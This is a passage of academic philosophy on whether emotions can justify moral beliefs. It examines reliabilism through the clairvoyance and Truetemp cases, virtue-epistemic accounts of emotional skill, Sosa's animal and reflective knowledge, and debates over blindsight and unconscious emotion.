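The best-known argument that reliability is not enough comes from Laurence BonJour. In Harrison's retelling, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance, or for or against his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no other evidence about where the President is. BonJour thinks Norman's belief is unjustified. As far as Norman can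 tell, he has no way of knowing where the President is, so he ought to treat the belief as an unfounded hunch and give it up.

Lehrer has a similar case about knowledge. A surgeon secretly implants in Mr Truetemp's head a device that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts these thoughts without checking a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp does not know the temperature, although a reliable process produces his true beliefs about it.

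Experimental philosophers have tested whether other people agree. In 2008, Swain and colleagues gave students a version of the Truetemp case in which a falling rock rewires a man's brain, so that he is always right about the temperature but does not know that he has this ability. The students rated their agreement that he knows it is 71 degrees in his room, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They were less willing to say that he knows after first reading about a chemist who recognises a poisonous mixture, a clear case of knowledge, and more willing after first reading about a man who had a "special feeling" about a coin toss and happened to be right. Swain and colleagues concluded that intuitions about Truetemp are too unstable to use against reliabilism.

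Ziółkowski (2019), in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, failed to replicate this result. Another team then ran three larger experiments, with 542 participants per condition in the first and 185 per condition in the other two.

| Experiment | No earlier case | After a clear case of knowledge | After a clear case without knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and colleagues, average rating from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
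| Larger experiment, falling rock, average rating from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Larger experiment, falling rock, percentage answering that he knows | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| Larger experiment, Lehrer's implant, percentage answering that he knows | 61% | 65% | 68% |

In the larger experiments, the earlier case made a substantial difference only when participants had to answer yes or no about the falling rock. The instability that Swain and colleagues reported is therefore doubtful. But the results do not support Lehrer's verdict either, since 61% of participants who read only his version of the story said that the man knows the temperature.

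This is limited evidence about justification. The experiments tested judgments about knowledge, and some participants may have taken "he knows" to mean little more than "he is right". In his story, Lehrer also tells readers that the process is reliable. None of the stories involved an emotion or a moral belief. Still, the results make it harder to reject reliabilism just by saying that Truetemp obviously lacks knowledge.

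### A woman who is repelled by strangers

Harrison constructs an emotional version of Norman's case, which she calls Emotional Clairvoyance. A woman's moral disgust is completely reliable at picking out people with odious characters, but she has no evidence for or against her having this ability. She passes a stranger in the street, feels revulsion, and forms the true belief that he has an odious character. Harrison thinks this belief is still unjustified, and Carter says the same about a man whose emotions are accurate only because a benevolent demon intervenes.

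Harrison supports her verdict by comparing the woman with the interviewer who has a bad feeling about a job candidate. If we think the interviewer's suspicion cannot justify her belief, Harrison expects us to say the same about the woman's revulsion. This comparison should not persuade a reliabilist, because only the woman's revulsion is reliable.

Harrison takes more seriously the objection that the woman's accuracy must come from clairvoyance rather than from her emotional system, since nobody can see from a passing glance what makes a stranger's character odious. An emotional reliabilist might therefore dismiss the case as emotional in name only. Harrison replaces it with a case in which a woman buys a flat white every morning from a randomly chosen café, unaware that some cafés sell very strong coffee. On the days when she drinks the strong coffee, she feels nervous about what lies ahead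 at work. By coincidence, those are nearly always days with something worth being nervous about, such as a performance review. Her nervousness is almost always fitting, but it doesn't seem to justify her belief that the day ahead is worrying.

The coffee case is less convincing than the one it replaces. The coffee would have made her just as nervous on a quiet day, and she drinks it on difficult days only by coincidence, so reliabilists who judge a process by how it would perform across a range of situations can deny that her nervousness is reliable. They cannot say this about the woman in the street, because her ability is stable. It is also unclear whether they can dismiss her case as irrelevant, since Harrison's definition of emotional reliabilism requires only that beliefs based on emotional experience tend to be true, and she bases her belief on her revulsion.

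But her revulsion lacks a suitable cognitive base, which may be why we distrust it. Suppose instead that she responded to subtle signs of cruelty in how the stranger treated a shop assistant, but could not say what the signs were. She would then resemble Jim after he left the conference room, and her belief would be much less obviously unjustified.

### Does she need a view of her own reliability?

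If the woman's belief about the stranger is unjustified, reliability is not enough for justification. Internalists usually also conclude that a person needs some perspective on what supports her belief or on how reliable she is. Harrison separates these claims because an externalist can accept that reliability is not enough and explain what is missing in some other way.

Michael Bergmann, whom Harrison quotes, states the argument for the further conclusion. Someone who is not aware of anything in favour of her belief cannot tell it apart from a stray hunch, so from her perspective it is an accident if the belief is true. The justified belief in reliability that Kriegel requires would give her that awareness. The woman has no such belief about her revulsion, and Norman has none about his clairvoyance.

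But if a belief about reliability has to rest on another such belief, the regress starts again. Lehrer and Cohen avoid this by requiring only that the person's reliability be probable given what she accepts. This requirement may be too easy to satisfy. Suppose the woman believed a fortune-teller who told her she was born with a gift for spotting wicked people, and has since built the rest of her opinions around this idea. Her reliability may now be probable given what she accepts, but it is strange to think that the fortune-teller provided the justification she lacked. Lehrer and Cohen admit that personal justification may not capture everything that makes a belief justified.

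Another difficulty concerns a small child who feels indignant for the first time when a boy is mocked for his stammer. She has no view about whether her indignation is reliable. Lehrer and Cohen would presumably deny that her moral belief is justified, since they say that a person who cannot evaluate the reliability of her perceptual beliefs may have plenty of true information but lacks justification and knowledge.

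They defend this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's distinction between an input system, which responds automatically to stimuli, and a central system, which can evaluate the result using everything the person knows. An adult like Ruth might accept what her indignation suggests because she knows that she slept well and is not easily offended, but the child can only react. Lehrer and Cohen acknowledge that not everyone will share their intuition. The intuition seems particularly unattractive in the child's case, because she can see the mockery that makes the other children's behaviour wrong, while the woman in the street sees nothing comparable.

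### Externalist repairs

Goldman's original theory already had a condition that may explain why Norman's belief is unjustified. A reliably formed belief is justified only if the person has no other reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief had she also used it. Norman could have reasoned that people do not normally find out where the President is without reading, hearing or seeing anything. The woman could have reasoned that nobody can judge a stranger's character at a glance. Such reasoning would probably have led them to give up their beliefs.

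This condition explains our intuitions quite well. The child has no similar reasoning available to her, and for Cohen's aliens, trusting clairvoyance is as sensible as trusting one's eyes. BonJour stipulates that Norman has no evidence against his having the power, but it is hard to imagine an ordinary adult who knows nothing that counts against it. However, the condition is vague about how much effort a person must make before a process counts as available. It also would not exclude the woman if she had grown up knowing too little about other people to doubt her revulsion. Anyone who thinks her belief would still be unjustified in that case needs a different explanation.

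John Greco thinks Norman lacks cognitive integration. According to Harrison, Greco requires a reliable process to be a stable part of the person's cognitive character. It should produce beliefs regularly, and those beliefs should be connected with her other beliefs and respond to evidence against them. Norman's clairvoyance, as BonJour describes it, seems too isolated. Greco allows that clairvoyance could be a source of knowledge if it were better integrated.

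Harrison objects that unjustified emotions can be integrated too. She returns to the biased interviewer and supposes that, by chance, almost every professional woman the interviewer distrusts really is duplicitous. Harrison thinks the interviewer's suspicion still justifies nothing, even though it is now reliable and fits well with the interviewer's other prejudices about women.

Greco also requires that a suspicion respond to contrary evidence, and one that fits with other prejudices may not. If a candidate's excellent references would not make the interviewer any less suspicious, her suspicion is poorly integrated. The objection is stronger if we imagine that such evidence would change her mind but she rarely comes across any. It is also hard to test Greco's idea on the woman in the street. If her revulsions were frequent and she kept comparing them with what she later learned about people,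 they would be well integrated, but she would also have a track record to rely on. An internalist could then attribute the justification of her beliefs to that track record.

Juan Comesaña combines reliabilism with evidentialism, the view that justification depends on the person's evidence. On his theory, a belief is justified if and only if the person bases it on evidence and forming that belief on that evidence is a reliable process. Norman has no evidence that the President is in New York, so his belief is unjustified. The woman who passes the stranger, unlike Norman, feels revulsion. Whether Comesaña's theory also counts her belief as unjustified depends on whether that revulsion is evidence.

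Harrison presents a dilemma, assuming that evidence must be accessible to the person on reflection. If an emotion provides evidence only when the person can identify the ordinary features it responds to, too few emotions qualify, and awe at a painting is again often excluded. If it is enough that the painting seems awesome, too many emotions qualify, including nervousness caused by coffee.

Evidentialists could avoid Harrison's assumption by counting whatever is in the person's mind as evidence, accessible or not. Harrison mainly objects that this mentalist option may not be properly internalist, but that is not a problem for a theory that is already partly externalist. A better objection is that the woman's revulsion is also in her mind, so it is unclear why it would not count as evidence. Comesaña could exclude the revulsion by requiring her evidence to include what she saw of the stranger,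 which does not support her belief. Ruth would meet this requirement because she heard what the manager said. But then what she heard would be her evidence, and her indignation would be only a reliable response to it.

Jack Lyons accepts that the clairvoyance objection refutes simple reliabilism. He argues that reliability is enough to justify basic beliefs, which are those justified without support from other beliefs. But a belief is basic only if it comes from a cognitive system that developed through both learning and innate constraints. Unlike human eyesight, Truetemp's implant did not develop this way, so he would need support from his other beliefs, which he does not have. Norman's case depends on how he became clairvoyant, which BonJour does not tell us.

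To use this solution, an emotional reliabilist would have to show that indignation can produce basic beliefs, even though it responds to what Ruth already believes about the manager and Daniel. Indignation plausibly develops through both learning and innate tendencies. But the interviewer learned her prejudice too, probably with the help of an innate tendency to distrust some people more than others. If her suspicion happens to be reliable, Lyons's condition excludes it less easily than it excludes a thermometer in somebody's head.

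## Does justification depend on emotional skill?

Truetemp's thoughts about the temperature are accurate, but the credit seems to belong to the surgeon who implanted the thermometer. Virtue epistemologists take this reaction seriously, because they think a belief's justification depends on whether it comes from a good quality of the believer. According to Harrison, some of them look to character traits, such as open-mindedness and intellectual courage, and others to abilities, such as good eyesight and memory. She thinks emotions fit badly into the theories about character, because someone who is afraid of a snake or disgusted by spoiled milk need not be showing any love of truth. Emotional abilities fit more easily into the theories that already count good eyesight.

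### Tim and Tim*

Carter starts from the idea, which Ernest Sosa traces to Thomas Reid, that an experience can justify a belief by causing it in the right way, even if the person never uses the experience as a premise. Carter uses two cases to argue that not every reliable way of causing a belief is a right way.

Tim always takes his emotions at face value. He feels fear exactly when something fearsome is present and admiration exactly when something admirable is, so his beliefs about value are true. But a benevolent demon, unknown to Tim, triggers these emotions at the right moments. Without the demon, Tim would feel them at the wrong moments and still believe them. Carter thinks Tim's beliefs are unjustified, because all Tim contributes is a habit of believing whatever he feels.

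Unlike Tim, Tim* has emotions that fit without any interference, but he needs the demon's help to draw the right conclusions from them. Left alone, he would fear a fearsome thing and conclude that it was funny or disgusting. Carter thinks Tim*'s beliefs are no better justified than Tim's. It is hard to imagine being as confused as Tim*, but people make milder mistakes of this kind, as when Ruth takes her envy of a rival's prize for indignation.

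Carter concludes that two skills are needed. Generative emotional skill is a disposition to respond to things with fitting emotions, which Tim lacks. Doxastic emotional skill is a disposition to move from an emotion to the corresponding true belief, which Tim* lacks. An emotional experience gives someone prima facie justification for a foundational belief about value if and only if the emotion comes from the first skill, the belief comes from the second, and the person is in a fit condition to use both. Carter still hopes that emotions can end the regress of justification, but he denies that an emotional experience can do so merely by being one.

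One objection is that Tim's doxastic skill looks more like naivety. Carter replies that if someone's emotions are excellent, turning them into true beliefs takes some skill, though very little. He borrows John Greco's comparison of two footballers. One who scores an easy goal from a brilliant pass deserves some credit, whereas one who isn't looking when the ball bounces off his head into the goal deserves none.

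Carter can credit Tim with this skill only because he judges it by what Tim would do if his emotions were fitting. By that standard, someone can be fully skilled while ignoring every sign that her emotions are misleading her, so the skill need not include the attention to defeaters that Hutton recommends. The standard seems too generous to people like Ruth, whose emotions are a mix of good and bad.

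### Skill, shape and situation

Carter takes his account of skill from Sosa, who proposed in 1980 that justification belongs primarily to stable dispositions that help us reach the truth. As *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* explains, particular beliefs are justified because they come from such dispositions. Sosa later divided a complete competence into three parts: having the skill, being in proper shape, and being properly situated. A good driver who is drugged or on an unusually slippery road keeps her skill but cannot drive well.

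Under this division, Ruth still has her skill at recognising humiliation after three hours' sleep, but she is in no shape to use it. On Carter's account, her indignation therefore doesn't justify her belief, even if she hasn't noticed how tired she is.

In 2007 Sosa compared beliefs to an archer's shots. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests the archer's competence, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Harrison takes justified beliefs in this comparison to be the adroit ones, so a justified belief can be false, just as a skilful shot can miss.

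Carter is less clear about this when he calls emotions "apt". He first says that any apt performance succeeds. If that includes emotions, Ruth's indignation at the half-heard quotation is not apt, because it does not fit, and it cannot justify her belief. But he then defines an apt emotion simply as one that comes from a generative competence, and adds that competences are fallible and justified beliefs can be false. He needs this second definition to allow that emotions can justify false beliefs.

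### Learning to feel the right thing

Harrison points out that Carter's account does not settle whether the specialist whose fear is an excellent guide to dogs but a poor guide to everything else has generative competence. The competence could cover all of a person's emotions, all her emotions of one type, or only her emotions of one type in one kind of situation. Harrison rejects the first option because it would be strange if Ruth's anger could justify a belief only if her shame, fear and joy were also reliable. Harrison chooses the third because of how people acquire emotional competences.

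Harrison builds on Ronald de Sousa's account of how children learn which emotions are appropriate. A child responds instinctively to typical situations, which de Sousa calls "paradigm scenarios", and comes to associate each response with features of the situation. Harrison thinks this learning continues throughout life and compares it with learning to taste wine. After enough practice, an expert can taste that a wine is a merlot, while a novice can only taste that it has a certain flavour and guess that merlots taste like that. The dog specialist has similarly become sensitive to the behaviour that makes some dogs fearsome. Because she learned this from dogs, we shouldn't expect it to help her recognise which spiders are fearsome.

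On Harrison's final view, an emotion immediately justifies a person's belief that something has a certain value if and only if she bases the belief on the emotion and has the emotion because she has emotionally learned that the thing has that value. She does not need to know that any learning took place or be able to say which features she responds to.

Harrison supports this view with a 2009 study by Pollak and colleagues, who showed children facial expressions as they gradually formed. Physically abused children recognised anger earlier and from fewer cues than other children, but were no better at recognising other emotions. Harrison infers that abused children have probably also learned to recognise fearsome behaviour through fear. This is plausible, but the study measured how early the children recognised an expression, not how often their fear was fitting, and a child could be very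 good at seeing that a stranger is angry and still be far too afraid of him.

### Competence under oppression

Harrison also uses her view to explain a claim by the feminist philosophers Alison Jaggar and Uma Narayan that oppressed people's emotions can be a valuable source of knowledge about their oppression. In one of Narayan's examples, a professor is prejudiced against some of his students. If he uses openly racist or sexist examples, sympathetic white male students may notice his prejudice as easily as its victims do. Those students are more likely to miss it if he dismisses the victims' questions or undervalues their work. The victims may still notice it from his expression, his body language and their own unease.

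Harrison explains this by saying that they have had more practice. Someone who has often seen how such treatment affects her standing and work becomes sensitive to the features that make it offensive. Belonging to the group makes this learning more likely, but some members never acquire the competence and some outsiders do.

A person can be competent with some emotions but not others. Harrison describes a man from a racial minority whose colleagues habitually mispronounce his name. He has come to see this as part of a wider disregard for his culture, and his indignation at it is reliably fitting. But he also tends to feel guilty when he corrects people, though he has done nothing wrong, and to admire people from other groups merely for getting his name right. On Harrison's view, his indignation can justify his belief that his colleagues wronged him, but his guilt cannot justify a belief that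 he wronged them, because it comes from false beliefs he has absorbed from his society.

The man's guilt may not have such a different origin from his indignation. If people bristled whenever he corrected them, repeated experience could have trained him to feel guilty. The man who grew up in a homophobic society may have acquired his indignation in much the same way. Harrison can say that neither man *learned* that anything was wrong, since nobody can learn what is false. But then the difference between learning and indoctrination depends partly on whether the resulting emotions track what makes acts wrong, and the person may be unable to tell whether they do.

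A reliabilist who describes processes narrowly can also explain the case, since the man's indignation at mispronunciations is reliable and his guilt at correcting people is not. The case therefore supports tying justification to particular kinds of situation but gives little support to the further claim that the competence must be learned.

### Is this a concession to internalism?

Carter calls his account externalist. He considers the objection that people could easily be wrong about which of their emotions come from skill, and so about which of their beliefs are foundational. He answers that externalists never required people to know this.

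The second Ruth, who works among affectionate teasers, shows how externalist the account is. Her skill at recognising put-downs is likely to lead to mistakes there. If that means she is not properly situated, only the first Ruth has a complete competence. The deceived Ruth, who hallucinates the whole meeting, is not properly situated either. Carter could say that the skill alone, which she still has, is enough for justification. That would respect the intuition about the demon's victims, but whether a disposition counts as a skill would still depend on how well it works in suitable conditions, and what is in her mind does not settle that.

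Sosa offers internalists something more by distinguishing two levels of knowledge. Someone has animal knowledge if her belief is apt, which means that it is true because of her competence. She needs no opinion about that competence. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. If K stands for animal knowledge and K⁺ for reflective knowledge, Sosa's 2007 formula is

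K⁺(*p*) ↔ K(K(*p*)).

Suppose Ruth believes that the manager's remark was wrong. She has animal knowledge of this if her emotional competence explains why her belief is true. She has reflective knowledge if she also knows that her competence explains why the belief is true, perhaps because she knows how accurate her past reactions to such remarks have been. A small child could have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge.

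In *The Virtue Epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall, Sosa explains why he thinks animal knowledge is inferior to reflective knowledge. He imagines Diana, a huntress, taking a long shot in the dark while drunk. She may hit her prey through superb archery, but it is still a bad shot to take. Similarly, Ruth may form a true belief through real sensitivity without considering whether she is in a fit state to judge. Perrine defends Sosa against Hilary Kornblith, who denies that reflective knowledge is superior or even a separate kind.

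This distinction gives internalists only part of what they want. Ruth's perspective on her own competence improves her knowledge, but she can have animal knowledge without it. The perspective must also be apt, and she may not be able to tell whether it is. She also has to use her own faculties to judge whether they are reliable. Sosa accepts this circularity as harmless. The circularity is more worrying for moral emotions, because Ruth has to check them against other moral beliefs.

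*Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* describes a larger concession in Sosa's recent work, which treats ordinary perceptual knowledge as resting on both how things appear and commonsense knowledge, such as that perceptions are usually accurate. If emotions worked the same way, Ruth's belief would rest on both her indignation and background knowledge that such indignation is usually right. This is close to Kriegel's view and would mean that her indignation does not justify her belief immediately.

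### Does skill answer the clairvoyance objection?

Sosa's two levels of knowledge may explain why people disagree about Norman the clairvoyant. Harrison notes that Norman lacks reflective knowledge because he has no suitable perspective on his power. If clairvoyance is one of his competences, he may still have animal knowledge. But someone who agrees with BonJour that Norman's belief is unjustified will not accept that he has either kind of knowledge.

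Carter's account explains what is wrong with Tim, whose emotions are accurate only because of the demon. It is less able to explain what is wrong with the woman whose revulsion reliably picks out strangers with odious characters. Her revulsion comes from her own stable disposition, not from a demon, and she goes on to form the right beliefs, so she appears to have both of Carter's skills. If Carter replied that her gift is not a skill, he would need to explain why, or "skill" would just be a label for whatever she lacks.

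A similar problem arises for the suggestion that she does not own her belief. Bayer (2014), in *Belief Ownership without Authorship*, criticises such a proposal by Greco and Daniel Breyer, who say that people with clairvoyance or implanted devices are not justified because their beliefs are not their own. This explains little unless we know what ownership involves. Palermos (2021) gives a more informative condition: a justified basic belief must come from a reliable, integrated system that could have defeated it. The woman's belief fails this condition if her revulsion would persist whatever else she learned about the stranger, but it may well pass if she would give it up on hearing that he was kind.

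Harrison's learning condition requires more than reliability, because two people can be equally reliable when only one of them has learned. It gives the result she wants for the woman whose coffee makes her nervous on difficult days, but many reliabilists could already handle that case easily. The woman repelled by strangers is a harder case. If she was born with her gift, Harrison's view implies that her revulsion justifies nothing. If she developed it over years of meeting people, she seems to have learned, unless emotional learning must work through features she can perceive. Harrison could add that requirement to exclude her, but then the lack of a suitable cognitive base would explain the verdict better than the lack of learning.

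### Whose ability is it?

In the interview with Marshall, Sosa quotes Aristotle's remark that a person can write something grammatical by chance or under someone else's supervision, but is proficient in grammar only if he does it from his own knowledge. Tim is like a pupil whose supervisor dictates every sentence. A good teacher, by contrast, gives the pupil an ability that remains after the teacher leaves.

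Suppose the demon rewires Tim's brain one night and then leaves forever. Tim now fears the same dogs as the specialist, because of the same features, and his fear no longer depends on anyone else. Carter's account of emotional justification does not require a person to acquire a skill in any particular way, so it implies that Tim's fear can now justify his beliefs. Harrison's account implies that it cannot, because Tim has not learned anything.

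Carter is stricter about knowledge. In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, Carter (2020) imagines improving the device in Truetemp's head. Lehrer thinks Truetemp lacks a belief about his own reliability, so the improved device gives him one and makes him base his thoughts about the temperature on it. Greco thinks Truetemp's process is poorly integrated with the rest of his mind, so a still better device integrates it. Carter grants that Truetemp now has an ability, but maintains that he still does not know the temperature, even if he paid for the operation, because the device compels his beliefs and bypasses his own exercise of his faculties. In *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of the book in which Carter develops this view, Tweedt explains that Carter requires knowledge to be autonomous as well as justified. Carter can therefore consistently say that an installed ability justifies a belief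 that is not knowledge.

This argument assumes that the original Truetemp lacks knowledge, though most survey participants who read only Lehrer's story disagreed. Even if Carter is right about Truetemp, the rewired Tim is different because nothing compels him to believe that a particular dog is fearsome. He sees the dog, becomes afraid, and can change his mind if its owner tells him that it is only playing. In other work, Carter argues that even some extreme cognitive enhancements are compatible with intellectual autonomy.

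Harrison has a different reason to exclude Tim, but it also excludes innate abilities. When she considers the objection that people are born afraid of snakes, she cites psychologists who think this fear appears only after some learning. If they are right, her account can allow that the fear justifies beliefs. But if some other fear were wholly innate and just as accurate, it is hard to see why it should justify beliefs less merely because evolution had produced it.

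A more realistic test is the small child who feels indignant for the first time when others mock a boy's stammer. If she has already learned from similar scenes, Harrison can say that her indignation justifies her belief that the mockery is wrong. If her response is innate, Harrison has to deny that it does, while Carter can accept that it does if the response is reliable. Harrison's answer is less attractive, since the child sees the mockery and responds to what makes it wrong. Most of us also owe our emotional abilities largely to parents and teachers we did not choose, and we do not usually think this makes the abilities less our own.

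## Can a state that nobody feels justify a belief?

The small child who feels indignant when others mock a boy's stammer may also be reliable and have good reasons, so we cannot tell from her case whether the feeling itself helps justify her belief. To isolate the feeling, philosophers have looked for mental states that carry accurate information without being conscious, and the best-known examples come from vision.

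### Blindsight

After damage to the visual cortex, some people report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter shows them an X or an O there and makes them guess which it is, many are right in a high proportion of trials. They believe they are only guessing and are surprised to learn how accurate they are. Psychologists call this condition blindsight.

In *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*, Smithies argues that these patients have no more justification for beliefs about the blind region than if they were guessing. A patient who learns of her track record can infer that her next guess is probably right, but her justification then comes from knowing that record. Someone who sees the X in the ordinary way does not need this inference. Smithies thinks the difference is that ordinary sight is phenomenally conscious, meaning there is something it is like to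 see the X.

Smithies develops this idea in his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), and he summarises the argument from blindsight in The Brains Blog's *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*. Patients withhold belief about the blind region until they learn that their guesses are reliable. This is entirely rational, since their problem is with perception, not reasoning. But if the unconscious visual information justified a belief, patients would be less than fully rational to withhold it, like a juror who ignores compelling evidence that the defendant is innocent. So the information does not justify the belief.

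Miyazono objects in *Book Symposium* that the premises do not all concern the same people. The evidence that patients reason normally and withhold belief comes from actual patients. But actual patients may believe they are unreliable about the blind region, and that belief would defeat any justification the unconscious information gave them. Smithies therefore stipulates that his hypothetical patients have no beliefs about their own reliability. Miyazono replies that such patients might not withhold belief.

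This is a good objection. Someone who thinks she is blind in one region has a reason to distrust her hunches about it, much as Ruth has a reason to distrust her indignation after only three hours' sleep. Kriegel could explain the patients' caution similarly, since they have no justified standing belief that their guesses are reliable.

### Adding everything except the feeling

Smithies also considers imaginary patients who do form beliefs. The philosopher Ned Block described super-blindsight, in which a person uses unconscious visual information in thought and action without being prompted to guess. Smithies thinks her beliefs are still unjustified, because she has gained only confidence and a reliable habit of forming beliefs. In hyper-blindsight, she can also tell, without inference, which unconscious visual states she is in. Smithies thinks this only adds a second reliable habit.

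The last case in this series is the unconscious duplicate, or zombie, a being whose internal states have the same causes and effects as ours but who feels nothing. Smithies assumes that zombies are conceivable, but not that they are possible. On his view, a zombie duplicate of Ruth could represent the meeting room and find the door as easily as Ruth does, but the duplicate would have no justified beliefs about either.

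Strictly speaking, she would have no beliefs at all. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, on The Brains Blog, Smithies explains that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it consciously when one considers the question. His account therefore includes the many beliefs that people hold without thinking about them. Someone can believe that Henry VIII had six wives while feeling nothing at that moment, but will consciously judge it to be true if the question comes up.

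The super-blindsight case supports Smithies only if reliability is not enough for justification, and he relies on clairvoyance cases like Norman's to show that it isn't. But a person with super-blindsight, unlike a clairvoyant, gets the information through her own eyes and a visual system that developed in the usual way, so Jack Lyons's reason for excluding Truetemp's implant does not apply to her.

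The duplicates raise a different problem. In the same *Book Symposium*, Raleigh asks how feelings could play any causal or explanatory role in his mind if his unconscious duplicate is causally and functionally exactly like him. This matters because Ruth's belief is doxastically justified only if she bases it on what supports it. Her duplicate would reach the same verdict by the same steps without the feeling, so it is hard to see how Ruth could base her belief on the feeling in particular.

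### Why should consciousness matter?

Smithies does not rely only on intuitions about cases. He is also an accessibilist, in the sense that he thinks you are always in a position to know which propositions you have justification to believe. He combines the two views in The Brains Blog's *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*:

1. A mental state justifies beliefs only if you are always in a position to know whether you are in it.
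2. Only phenomenally individuated states meet this condition.
3. Therefore, only phenomenally individuated states justify beliefs.

A phenomenally individuated state is one whose nature consists in how it feels or, for a belief, in its disposition to cause conscious judgements.

To support accessibilism, Smithies asks us to suppose that blindsight could justify a patient's belief without justifying her in thinking that she has this justification. She might then be justified in believing "There is an X there, but I have no justification for believing so". Smithies compares this to having another drink while believing that you shouldn't. Eric Thomson, a commenter on the blog, suggests that the patient could instead think "There is an X there, but I don't know if I am justified in believing it". Smithies considers this irrational too. That seems severe, since people often keep a moral belief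 while wondering whether their grounds for it are any good. Smithies could say that these people fall short of an ideal, but then it is less clear why the ideal should determine whether an actual person's belief is justified.

In *Consciousness and its place in epistemology*, Berger doubts that people know their own experiences so well. Dental patients sometimes report pain where the nerve is dead or anaesthetised, perhaps because anxiety makes them mistake the drill's vibration for pain. Smithies answers that people can have infallible justification for beliefs about their experiences and still form false beliefs about them. He would presumably say the same about people who misidentify their emotions.

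### The case for unconscious justification

In *Unconscious Perceptual Justification*, Berger, Nanay and Quilty-Dunn (2018) argue that unconscious perception can plausibly justify beliefs. One of their examples is P.S., a patient who had no conscious experience of the left side of things after brain damage. In the 1980s, Marshall and Halligan showed her pairs of pictures of houses, with flames on the left side of one house in each pair, and asked which house she would prefer to live in. She thought the question was silly because the houses looked the same to her. But when they made her choose, she picked the house that was not burning about 75–80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

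Berger and colleagues think that P.S. saw the flames unconsciously and formed an unconscious, justified belief that the house was on fire. They point out that we would think her less reasonable if she had picked the burning house 80% of the time. In another of their examples, you are on public transport and suddenly feel that someone is watching you. You look up and meet a stranger's eyes. If you had unconsciously seen the stranger looking at you, it would be odd to say your belief was no more rational than one caused by a bump on the head.

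The interpretation of the experiment is disputed. Ian Phillips suggests that P.S. may have been reluctant to report the flames rather than wholly unconscious of them. Even if she was unconscious of them, they may have made her averse to one picture without giving her any belief about a fire. Berger and colleagues ask whether unconscious perception could justify beliefs if it existed, and do not try to prove that it does.

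Their main argument is a dilemma for anyone who thinks that perception must be conscious to justify beliefs. If consciousness does not consist in what a state does, an unconscious duplicate's perceptions could do everything that ours do, and it is mysterious why only ours should justify anything. If it does, we can ask whether justification requires the functions that conscious states have according to the leading scientific theories.

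On the global-workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to a system that broadcasts information widely through the brain. Berger and colleagues reply that a perception can be a good reason for a belief even if it has no effect on what anybody believes, just as throwing a banana at the president can be illegal even if nobody has ever done it. On higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the person is suitably aware of being in it. But thinking "I see red" does not seem to make seeing red better evidence that something is red. Other theories tie consciousness to attention. Attention may let you see the exact shade of a strawberry, but you could be justified in believing that it is red without attending to it.

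The dilemma works well against someone who has only an intuition that consciousness matters. Smithies explains why it matters by arguing that we can know by introspection which conscious states we are in, and that justification requires this kind of knowledge to be available. Berger and colleagues say that assuming such a requirement begs the question against them. But they do not refute accessibilism, and they admit that some strong form of internalism could settle the matter.

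Most epistemologists, including many on both sides of this debate, think that perceptual beliefs are based on perceptual experiences and get their justification from them. Lyons argues in *Two Dogmas of Empirical Justification* that there is good reason to deny both claims. On his theory, a perceptual belief's justification depends on the cognitive system that produced it, so even an unconscious duplicate of a person could have justified perceptual beliefs. If he is right, defenders of the justificatory thesis cannot argue that the feel of indignation justifies beliefs just as the feel of seeing does, because the feel of seeing does not justify them.

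### From perception to emotion

Smithies's reply to the philosopher Jessie Munton on The Brains Blog suggests that his theory doesn't help emotional dogmatism, the view that an emotion can justify a moral belief by its feel. Munton imagines a super-blindsighter who has a distinctive feeling whenever she is inclined to form an accurate belief about the blind region. Smithies thinks the feeling gives her no immediate justification. A feeling of confidence can itself be unjustified, and he argues that a state that needs justification cannot be where justification begins. Indignation needs justification too, as Deonna and Teroni argue. By Smithies's reasoning, Ruth's indignation cannot immediately justify her belief that the manager's remark was wrong, even though she feels it.

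Smithies's theory also allows justified moral beliefs that involve no emotion. It requires consciousness, and Priya consciously heard the remark and consciously judged that it was wrong, even though she felt nothing about it.

### Are there unconscious emotions?

Some philosophers and psychologists think that emotions are felt by definition, which makes "unconscious emotion" a contradiction. To avoid a dispute about the word "emotion", we can use "functional affect" for internal states, felt or not, that influence attention, judgement and action as emotions do.

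In experiments published in 2005, Piotr Winkielman and colleagues showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty participants then poured and drank more of a beverage after the happy faces than after the angry ones, but their reports of how they felt did not change. The researchers concluded that basic affective reactions can be unconscious.

The participants may have felt something too slight to report, an objection Phillips raises about P.S. Their reaction may also not have been an emotion, since it may only have changed how much they wanted the drink. Even if it was an unfelt emotion, it would have been a poor basis for a belief about the drink, because a stranger's smile has nothing to do with how good a drink is. P.S. apparently responded to flames, which are a good reason not to live in a house, but it is unclear whether her response was emotional. So neither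 study provides a clear example of an unfelt emotion responding to a good reason.

We can still imagine an unfelt emotion. Suppose Ruth hears the manager's remark, her jaw tightens, she stops looking at him, and she comes to believe that the remark was wrong, without feeling indignant. A reliabilist will ask how often such reactions lead to true beliefs, just as if Ruth had felt them. On the reasons view, what Ruth heard can justify both her reaction and her belief. Smithies can also count her belief as justified, because she consciously heard the remark and has background beliefs about how people should treat one another. On his theory, the unfelt reaction does not add to this justification.

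The views differ more if the cognitive base is unconscious too. Suppose Ruth is absorbed in her notes and does not consciously hear the remark, but her brain registers the sneer in the manager's voice, and she comes to believe that he has just done something wrong. If such beliefs are usually true, a reliabilist can say that hers is justified. Smithies has to deny this unless Ruth has some other support for her belief. Deonna and Teroni would probably deny it as well, since they require her to be aware of the features that make the remark wrong.

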